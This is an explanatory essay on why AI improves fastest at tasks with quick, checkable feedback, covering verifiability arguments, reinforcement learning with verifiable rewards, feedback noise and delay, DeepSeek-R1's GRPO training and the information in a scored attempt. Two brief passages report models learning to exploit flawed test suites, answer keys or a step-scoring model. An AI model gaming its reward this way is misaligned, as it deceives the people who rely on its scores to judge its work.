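# Why AI Progress Is Uneven: Fast, Checkable Feedback and Slow, Noisy Feedback

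## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly at playing board games, solving mathematical problems and writing computer code, but more slowly at creative work, planning strategy and coping with the particulars of a real workplace. A common explanation is that AI systems improve faster at tasks where they can get quick, cheap and reliable feedback on their attempts during training.

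A short computer program is among the easiest things to check, and a diet is among the hardest. A computer can test the program in a fraction of a second, so a developer can try thousands of versions in an hour and know which ones work. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives "Eat only bison and broccoli" as the opposite case. Anyone can propose that diet in a moment, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a general population. This difference matters for AI because of how developers train it.

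### Learning from scored attempts

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in several stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word-piece, or token, in a very large body of text. The token that actually comes next is the right answer, so feedback is immediate and costs almost nothing, whatever the subject. But the model learns to predict what people usually write, and people often write things that are wrong.

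Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring whole attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and someone has prepared ten lists with known medians. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can write eight different versions, which a test program then runs. Two versions get every list right and earn a reward of 1. The other six fail on lists of even length and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the good versions are 0.75 above average and the bad ones 0.25 below. The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices behind the good versions slightly more probable and those behind the bad ones slightly less, in proportion to those gaps. On the next round, perhaps three of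 eight versions pass. The cycle repeats over thousands of problems, and no one has to show the model a correct function.

Researchers call one complete attempt, from task to score, an episode. They call the system being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns situations into text or actions. The test program in the example is a verifier, which is anything used to judge whether an attempt succeeded, such as an answer key, a test suite, a program that checks proofs, or another model.

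Scored attempts of this kind became central to training language models only recently. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked on Tesla's driver-assistance software, describes the change in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). At the start of that year, laboratories pretrained a model, tuned it briefly on example answers, and then tuned it briefly with RL against human preferences. During 2025 they added a long fourth stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each attempt. This stage used computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining, and by Karpathy's account it produced most of the year's gains. Models began to break problems into intermediate steps and to abandon approaches that weren't working. He argues that people could not have taught them this by example, because nobody knew which lines of reasoning suit a language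 model. He also calls the rewards "non-gameable", which is too strong, because test suites and answer keys contain mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises with the logarithm of training time. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes several times as much training as the last, with many more attempts to grade. A verifier that runs in milliseconds can keep up, but human graders and large models acting as graders soon cannot. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) treats the cost of such graders as a strict bottleneck on this stage of training.

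### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement of the idea is Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a blog post of July 2025. Wei helped create the reasoning model o1 at OpenAI and later moved to Meta. He begins by noting that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can soon tell whether the site works. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, more or less requires adding them again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and many scientific hypotheses are easy to state but slow to test.

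Preparation can move a task from one group to another. A math contest problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has the answer key, and code becomes quick to check once somebody has written enough test cases. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check most answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure names.

The word "verifiable" tends to hide a distinction that Kim draws in *Rethinking Verifiability*. Some problems can be checked as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests. Others can be checked only with privileged information, such as the answer key to a mathematics contest. An answer key is good enough for training, but when the model faces a problem nobody has solved, there is no key, and the model has only what it learned from the old problems. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei cites as the great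 public example of his idea, works on problems of the first kind. It proposes and tests many candidates for a single open question, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. It doesn't need to do well on other problems, because the goal is to answer that one question.

Wei draws his law from these examples: the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He divides verifiability into five parts.

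1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

The median function does well on the first four. It falls short on the fifth because each version either passes or fails, though Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. The diet fails on speed, and it fails on noise because people stray from diets and fall ill for unrelated reasons. It arguably also fails on objective truth, because people may disagree about whether a longer life on bison and broccoli counts as a benefit.

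Wei expects the law to hold because of how neural networks are trained. When all five properties are present, a network can take very many small learning steps, each carrying a lot of signal. He thinks the same speed of iteration explains why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

The reasoning is plausible, but "law" is a strong word for it. Wei offers no unit for measuring verifiability and no data showing a proportional relationship. His evidence is that most of the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that researchers have proposed were easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. Yet he also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, and Karpathy calls benchmarks verifiable "almost by construction". The record therefore contains many checkable tasks that AI has mastered but very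 few uncheckable ones for comparison. The second half of the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can always explain a failure by saying the task was impossible. Wei does make the claim easier to test by giving a rough date. He expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years.

### Karpathy's three conditions, and a fourth factor

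Karpathy reached a similar view by asking which jobs a new kind of computing automates. In *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, he writes that the best predictor in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result, because then the network can practise. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

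Efficiency covers roughly what Wei means by fast and scalable checks. Resetting is not on Wei's list, but it also matters. A company can often tell within a day that a negotiation went badly, but it cannot repeat the negotiation with the other side's memory wiped. Karpathy says that when a task does not meet the three conditions, skill at it must come from imitating people or from generalisation, the spread of ability from trained tasks to untrained ones.

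Even when results can be checked automatically, people still have work to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Karpathy's notion of verifiability in a simple model of human effort on jobs done by AI. If *E* is the size of the job and *ν* is the share of it that is new, people must still spend about *ν* × *E* of effort deciding what they want. Automatic checks reduce the effort of reviewing and correcting the output, but not the effort of deciding. The argument rests on assumptions, not measurements, but it points to a limit on the slogan that AI automates whatever one can verify, because somebody still has to choose what to verify.

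By the spring of 2026, Karpathy thought checkability was only part of the explanation. In a talk to company founders, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he attributed capability to a mix of "verifiable" and "labs care". Labs build many training environments for code because code is worth a lot of money, and they neglect other checkable fields. His example is chess, which OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes the improvement largely to somebody at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess to the pretraining text, though some observers took it for a general rise in intelligence. Chess was already checkable before GPT-4, so checkability cannot explain the timing of the improvement.

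A written summary of the talk turns this into a formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Karpathy tells his readers that an AI model wrote that summary, and nobody has put numbers into the formula. The formula is best read as a reminder that a field can lag because it lacks just one factor. In a post on X, Karpathy (2026) wrote in his own words that expected revenue dictates what laboratories include in RL training, and added that he was "Still not 100% satisfied with this".

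The refinement makes the account more realistic but also harder to refute. If AI does badly in a field with excellent feedback, a supporter can now reply that the laboratories neglected it. Ruling that out would require a separate measure of the laboratories' attention, such as spending or the number of training environments. Karpathy's advice to founders does offer a test. He tells them that valuable, checkable fields exist outside the laboratories' current training, and that a small company can build its own environment for one of them and get good results. If companies that tried this repeatedly failed, that would be evidence against his claim.

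### Three claims under one name

People who cite Wei or Karpathy often treat three claims as one, though each could be true or false separately. The first is that good feedback explains where AI has already advanced. The second is that AI will next master the fields that have good feedback. The third is that slow feedback outside the laboratory may limit how fast AI can change fields such as medicine, however capable the models become.

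Wei and Karpathy both hold that feedback explains past progress. According to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, Wei has used it to explain why models excel at competition mathematics but struggle to translate rare languages. Amodei gives feedback a smaller role. In his interview with Patel, he lists seven ingredients of progress, including computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, and the length of training. Another is a goal that training can pursue at enormous scale, and he counts both text prediction and RL as such goals.

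Wei and Karpathy also make this forecast. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) quantify it for the whole American economy in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They had a language model rate 17,951 job tasks on eight features that make RL practical, including how the result is verified, how easily software can simulate the setting, and how often feedback arrives. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76 out of 100. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, and construction averaged 8. Power plant operators ranked much higher than on older measures of exposure to AI, while musicians, chief executives and microbiologists ranked lower. Two other language models gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.97. This agreement shows that the ratings are stable, but it can't show that they are right, because the index measures how trainable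 a task looks rather than whether AI has since learned it.

Amodei doubts the strict form of the forecast. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks that people can verify to tasks they cannot, and that he was only a little uncertain about tasks like planning a Mars mission, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is right, feedback determines where AI progresses first but has much less effect on what it can eventually do.

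Recent results still show a gap. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two tasks at one date, so they don't show whether the gap is closing.

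The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the main proponents of the claim about limits on change in the world. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, where better models cannot remove them. The blogger oliviahelens rejects this view in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calling it comforting and arguing that it underrates what superintelligent AI could change. Amodei's view is somewhere between the two. He expects AI to spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast", because companies must still get legal approval, change security permissions and rewrite old software before they can use it.

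## How do delay, noise, checkability and cost differ?

Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions each combine qualities that can vary separately. Four of these qualities are enough to compare most activities. Delay, or latency, is the time between an attempt and its result. Noise is how much that result differs from the true quality of the attempt, through chance or error. Checkability is how far a machine can judge success by a standard that competent people agree on. It is narrower than Wei's verifiability, which also includes speed and low noise. Cost per attempt is the money, computing, labour or harm that one scored attempt requires.

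The table places eight activities on all four. The entries are rough judgements of the typical case.

| Activity | Delay | Noise | Checkability | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, played by programs | Seconds to minutes | None in the result of a game, but a lot in what it implies about one move | Complete, since the rules settle the winner | A little computing |
| Competition mathematics | Seconds | Low | High once someone has the answer key | A little computing |
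| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Low | High for whatever the tests cover | A little computing |
| Daily weather forecasts | One day | Moderate, since one dry day can't refute a 30% chance of rain | High, since instruments record the weather | Almost nothing |
| Advertising clicks | Seconds to days | Very high, since most people ignore even a good advertisement | High for clicks, lower for benefit to the business | Cents to a few dollars |
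| Drug trials | Months to years | High for any one patient | High for survival, lower for pain or mood | Thousands of dollars, and possible harm |
| Geopolitical forecasts | Weeks to decades | Very high, since each event happens once | High for an exact question, low for a vague one | Almost nothing |
| Founding a company | Years | Very high | Partial, since founders want other things besides profit | Years of work and often a great deal of money |

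An activity's place in one column is a poor guide to its place in the others. Clicks and patients' recoveries are both noisy signals, but an advertiser can collect a million responses in a day. A geopolitical forecast costs about as little as a weather forecast, but it may take a thousand times as long to find out whether it was right. Engineers who fire a rocket engine on a test stand know within minutes whether it worked, but each test is expensive.

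### How many attempts noise requires

Random noise is the easiest problem to put a price on, because repetition cures it. Suppose a developer has two versions of a system, one that succeeds on 50% of attempts and one that succeeds on 55%, and wants to find out which is better. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the versions were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the gap is real, the test will find it 80% of the time. The number of attempts that each version needs is roughly

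n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. The term in square brackets measures how widely pass-or-fail results scatter. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 attempts per version. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller improvements take far more attempts to detect. Telling 50% from 52.5% takes about 6,300 attempts per version, and telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000.

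If each attempt takes a second, all 3,120 attempts take 52 minutes one after another, or one second on 3,120 processors. If each takes two years, as in a long patient trial, doctors can still enrol all 3,120 patients at once and have their answer in two years. The comparison costs about $3 at a tenth of a cent per attempt, but about $31 million at $10,000 per patient.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slightly on weak evidence, rather than running a test like this before every update, and relies on later updates to cancel the mistakes. The same arithmetic still applies over the whole run, because training cannot distinguish good behaviour from lucky behaviour until enough results have accumulated.

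### Random noise and misleading feedback

Repetition does not help when the feedback is wrong in the same direction every time, or when there is no pattern to find. Psychologists had identified both limits in human experts before anyone trained a language model with rewards. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their disagreement about when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that confident intuitions go wrong. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and acted on it with good results.

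Kahneman and Klein found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition develops only in what they call a high-validity environment, with stable links between cues that a person could notice and what happens next. The person also needs prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom detect infections before the blood tests turn positive, have both. Long-term political forecasters don't have a high-validity environment. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They describe such forecasting, along with predicting the price of individual stocks, as a nearly "zero-validity" activity.

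Learning requires predictable patterns as well as good feedback. Stock prices move every second, anyone can read them, and nobody disputes them. But if public information reliably predicted a stock's rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed the price up, so practice does little to improve predictions. In poker, the result of any one hand is very noisy, but the game has high validity, meaning that what players can see is reliably related to their odds of winning. A good player still loses many hands but gets steadily better at choosing bets with experience.

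Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such mixtures are normal. The same caution applies to the table above, because only particular tasks, not whole fields such as medicine or business, have a single place on each of the four scales.

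Noise doesn't affect people and machines equally, however. In a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical predictions, mostly in psychology and medicine, the mechanical method was more accurate in 63, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the rest. Kahneman and Klein explain that a statistical method is more likely than a person to detect weak cues and, unlike a person, applies them the same way every time. Noise that would keep a person from learning may therefore be only a minor obstacle for a machine that can study 100,000 cases. But Kahneman and Klein add that the method needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and circumstances that don't change so much that it goes out of date. Slow, rare events often fail to meet these conditions.

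The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" feedback from "wicked" feedback. His best-known example of the wicked kind is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. The physician felt patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. His feedback was plentiful, clear and quick enough to build a reputation on, but it misled him about his skill at diagnosis.

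*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the idea more exactly by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. Learning is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In the paper's running example, a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and hiring more high scorers can't fill that gap. The same problem affects people judging the odds of founding a successful company, because failed entrepreneurs disappear from view and success looks more likely than it is.

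Hogarth and colleagues add that heavy random noise can make prediction harder than a mild systematic mismatch does, so a kind environment is not always easier. More data helps with random noise but might do nothing for a systematic error. A model whose test suite always misses the same bug is in much the same position as the typhoid doctor.

### What delay costs a learner

Delay does harm because the learner has to keep making decisions while it waits for feedback. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives the example of an advertising engine that must choose ads for other visitors before it knows whether the first visitor clicked. The paper measures the harm as regret, the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the learner's total reward.

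The size of the harm depends on whether the world holds still. In a stochastic problem, each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution, as with a drug that works equally well this year and next. A result from last month is then as informative as a result from today, so it doesn't matter in what order results arrive. The learner can store them in a queue for each option and feed them to an ordinary algorithm whenever it asks for one. The only loss comes from extra choices made while results are still on their way:

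regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding)

The gap is how much worse an option is, on average, than the best one. This bound assumes that the delay does not depend on the outcome, so it would not hold as stated if, for example, failures came to light sooner than successes.

In an adversarial problem there is no fixed distribution, and the learner must be ready for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent has chosen. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an ordinary algorithm. Whenever every copy is still waiting for a result, they start another. With a constant delay of τ steps they need τ + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only its own share of the steps. If the ordinary algorithm has regret f(n) after n steps, the combination has regret of at most

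(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1))

An algorithm whose regret grows as the square root of the number of steps has a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps without delay. In the adversarial case, a delay of 99 steps raises this tenfold, to 100 × √100 = 1,000. In a stochastic problem with two options and a gap of 0.05, the same delay adds at most 0.05 × 99, or about 5.

These formulas give upper limits, so the true regret could be lower. Joulani and colleagues had matching lower limits only for learners that find out what every option would have earned. More recent work covers multi-armed bandits, where learners see only the result of the option they chose. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) puts the lowest achievable adversarial regret at about √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T the number of steps and D the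 sum of all the delays. Delay therefore adds a term to the regret, which corrects the 2013 account. With a constant delay, that term grows as fast as the rest of the regret, so its share doesn't shrink in a longer run. In the example above, D is 990,000 and the added term is about 995. In stochastic problems, the added term doesn't grow with the length of the run.

Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where each episode consists of many linked decisions. When the costs change from episode to episode and the learner eventually sees all of them, its regret grows as the square root of the sum of the number of episodes and the total delay. With 10,000 episodes and a delay of 99 on each, that square root is again 1,000.

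In all of these results, delay means the number of decisions made before feedback arrives, so a two-year wait adds no delay if nobody has to decide anything in the meantime. The results also suggest that delay does less damage in medicine than in business or politics. Human biology changes little during a drug trial, so old findings stay useful. Competitors and governments react to one another, so feedback that takes five years to arrive may describe conditions that no longer exist.

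### A fixed menu of options needs few rounds

Regret counts every poor choice made during learning. Those choices matter a great deal to patients, but much less to a developer who only wants a good model at the end. The developer is often limited more by the number of sequential rounds, cycles in which results must arrive before anyone can choose the next attempts.

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) notes that all clinical trials treat patients in groups, with each group treated at the same time and its results shaping the next group's treatment. For two treatments, the paper finds that using a very small number of groups, instead of adjusting after every patient, comes close to the best possible result.

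Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any fixed number of options. Their method gives each remaining option to equal numbers of patients, drops the options that are clearly worse at the end of each batch, and gives the current leader to everyone in the last batch. With K options, T patients and M batches, the regret in the hardest case grows roughly as

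√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For a million patients, ignoring the factor for the number of options and some smaller terms, one batch gives a regret of 1,000,000, two give 10,000, three give about 2,700 and four give about 1,600. Adjusting after every patient gives 1,000, so most of the benefit comes from the first two or three batches. In the three-batch plan, the first batch ends after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000, and everyone else receives the winning option. Gao and colleagues also proved that choosing batch sizes along the way, based on earlier results, does essentially no better than fixing them in advance.

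Three batches run one after another take six years if each takes two. A long delay is tolerable when the task is to choose from an existing list, because all the options can be tested in one batch.

### A neural network needs many

The attempts a neural network makes in training can't all be listed in advance, because they depend on its weights, which change with each round of results. Suppose a problem takes ten correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 20% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten million attempts, so even a batch of a million will probably contain no success to learn from. But the same model solves two-step problems once in 25 attempts. If practice on those raises its accuracy to 50% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, and a batch of a few thousand will probably contain a success. The ten-step problem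 is of little use for training until the model has learned from the two-step problems, so the two rounds can't run in parallel. Training runs of this kind commonly take thousands of successive updates.

Mathematicians have proved something similar about searches for the lowest point of a function, which is how neural network training works in outline. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and so have no false bottoms, but which may have sharp creases. They let an algorithm check a very large number of points in each round. In a space with enough dimensions, the error after r rounds on the hardest functions is still at least about

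GD / (2√(r + 1))

where G limits how steep the function is and D is the width of the region to search. Ordinary methods that check one point per round achieve the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds, however many points the algorithm checks in each.

The proof uses functions whose hidden solution is split into blocks. A function's value at any point depends on whichever block dominates there, and later blocks stay masked until the algorithm has found the earlier ones. An algorithm therefore can't learn about the fifth block before the fifth round, just as someone on a treasure hunt can't read the fifth clue before the fourth has led to it.

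Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, proved a comparable limit for a broader class of functions, which may have several valleys as well as creases. In high dimensions the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error the searcher will accept, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many rounds. Large numbers of parallel checks don't change that. They help much more in one dimension, where a searcher can cut a line into many pieces and test them all together. Checking 999 points per round there can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of about ten. A network with billions of weights is far from this one-dimensional case, because each weight is a dimension.

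These theorems are about the worst possible functions, and real networks may be easier to optimize. Balkanski and Singer list cases where parallel work does help. One is a function that sums many separate parts, such as a model's total error over many training examples, because different processors can handle different examples. Developers rely on this whenever they score a large batch of attempts before an update. A bigger batch makes each update less noisy and may allow somewhat larger steps, but later updates still have to be done in sequence.

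### Which combinations stop reinforcement learning

If enough attempts can run side by side, two simple products give the time and the cost of training:

time = rounds × delay

cost = rounds × attempts per round × cost per attempt

Money can buy more attempts per round, but the rounds still have to run one after another. A thousand rounds take about 17 minutes if each result arrives in a second, 2.7 years if it arrives in a day, and two thousand years if it takes two years. A drug company that waits two years for each result gets only five rounds in a decade, however many patients it pays to enroll.

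Heavy noise alone can be overcome by paying for more results. Advertising has some of the noisiest results in the table, but they come quickly and each costs little, so a company can collect as many as it needs. High cost alone is also manageable if results come quickly, though a developer may have to settle for fewer rounds or a smaller model. Daily weather forecasting has a delay of one day, which would add up over a thousand rounds, but a system can learn from decades of past weather records without waiting. Long delays are also manageable when people have already narrowed the choice to a few fixed options, which is why drug trials can work.

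Direct reinforcement learning fails when feedback is slow and the system needs many successive rounds of it to become competent. No amount of money fixes this unless someone finds a faster result that can stand in for the slow one. Systematically wrong feedback makes training fail however fast it arrives, because more of it makes the model better at the wrong thing. Training also fails when there is no pattern to learn, as with short-term stock prices, where better feedback would only show this sooner.

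Founding a company combines several of these problems. Results take years and depend heavily on luck, while competitors and customers keep changing. Nobody can found the same company 1,560 times under the same conditions, so nobody can run enough trials to tell a 50% chance of success from a 55% chance. A system could still learn parts of the work, such as pricing or advertising, where a firm gets thousands of comparable results a week, but it couldn't learn the whole job from its own successes and failures.

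## How much does a model learn from one checked attempt?

The time and cost of training depend on how many attempts a model needs, and so on how much it learns from each one. A program that marks an attempt only right or wrong gives the model very little new information, however long the attempt was. Training on such marks has still produced large gains. The best-documented early case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

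### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model called R1-Zero. They started with a pretrained model, gave it no worked examples to copy, and trained it only on mathematics, code and logic problems whose answers a program could check.

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all.
2. A program checked every answer. It compared the result of a maths problem with the answer key, and it ran code on prepared tests. It ignored the quality of the reasoning, though a separate reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended.
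3. The training software compared each answer's reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same question and adjusted the weights to favour the better ones.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage of an answer, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group:

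Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87 and the wrong ones get −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights.

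If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every answer's score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from them. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. They are rare when the model succeeds half the time, but at a 1% success rate about 85% of groups contain no right answer.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. It maximises the average of

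min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

where ρ is the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a right answer with an advantage of 1.73 earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. The KL term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and β sets its strength. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

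Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common result from several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 as the model began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. Accuracy and length both jumped after training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

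R1-Zero wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 with extra training stages that used example answers and other kinds of reward.

### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated how little information such training uses in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measured it in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since the model wrote the attempt itself, the only new information is the verdict. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

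H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25%, and about 0.08 when it is 1%. A success that had a 1% chance is very informative, at 6.6 bits, but it comes once in a hundred attempts, and each of the failures carries only about 0.015 bits. The same average of 0.08 applies at 99% success. Ord points out that this could make it slow to train a competent model to the very high reliability that many practical uses require.

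Pretraining supplies far more information. GPT-4 uses about 100,000 distinct tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits if nothing else is known. A model that has learned how common each token is needs about 11 bits. Once the model can use the preceding text, the next token is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token adds about 3 bits for most of training. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text, which also gives 3 bits per token.

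By mid-2025, reasoning models were using 10,000 tokens or more on a hard maths problem. Ord guessed that an attempt at a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half might need a million tokens of output. The table applies his method to these lengths.

| Training | Bits per token | Tokens needed to match one token of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 3 | 1 |
| 10,000-token attempts, 50% success | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
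| 10,000-token attempts, 1% success | 0.000008 | About 370,000 |
| Million-token attempts, 50% success | 0.000001 | 3 million |

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and actual learning may fall well short of them in either kind of training.

### Why longer tasks look harder

In a longer task, a single verdict usually covers more tokens, and the success rate tends to be lower. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and about 0.004% of thousand-step tasks.

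The verdict also doesn't identify which steps led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. If it gets 99 steps right and the last one wrong, training discourages all 100.

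Enough attempts will average this out, but the number can be very large. For the model that completes 37% of hundred-step tasks, a change to its weights that makes one step perfect raises the success rate from 36.6% to 37.0%. By the usual formula for comparing two success rates, detecting that gain reliably takes about 270,000 attempts with the change and as many without it. Checking only that step would take roughly 800 of each.

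General habits are much easier to learn from a final verdict. If double-checking its work raises a model's accuracy on every step from 99% to 99.5%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 61%. About 64 attempts with double-checking and 64 without are enough to detect the difference. This may help explain why R1-Zero picked up habits such as reviewing its own reasoning, which are useful on almost every problem, even though DeepSeek scored only its final answers.

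One remedy is to score each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If four steps score +1, +1, −2 and −1 after normalisation, their tokens get −1, −2, −3 and −1. The third step, where the reasoning went wrong, gets the largest penalty. But the method depends on the second model's judgement, and DeepSeek avoided such models for R1's reasoning tasks after finding that the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

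### Why one bit can still teach a lot

Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, as Ord acknowledges. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million verdicts on whether its answers were correct. At one bit each at most, they contained less than 0.7 megabytes of information, compared with nearly four terabytes for GPT-4's pretraining by Ord's figures. Training on those verdicts still raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold.

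Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt. A program graded on ten tests has eleven possible scores, which could carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord accepts that partial credit raises the limit, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score. The limit rises slowly, because a score needs 1,024 equally likely levels to carry ten bits.

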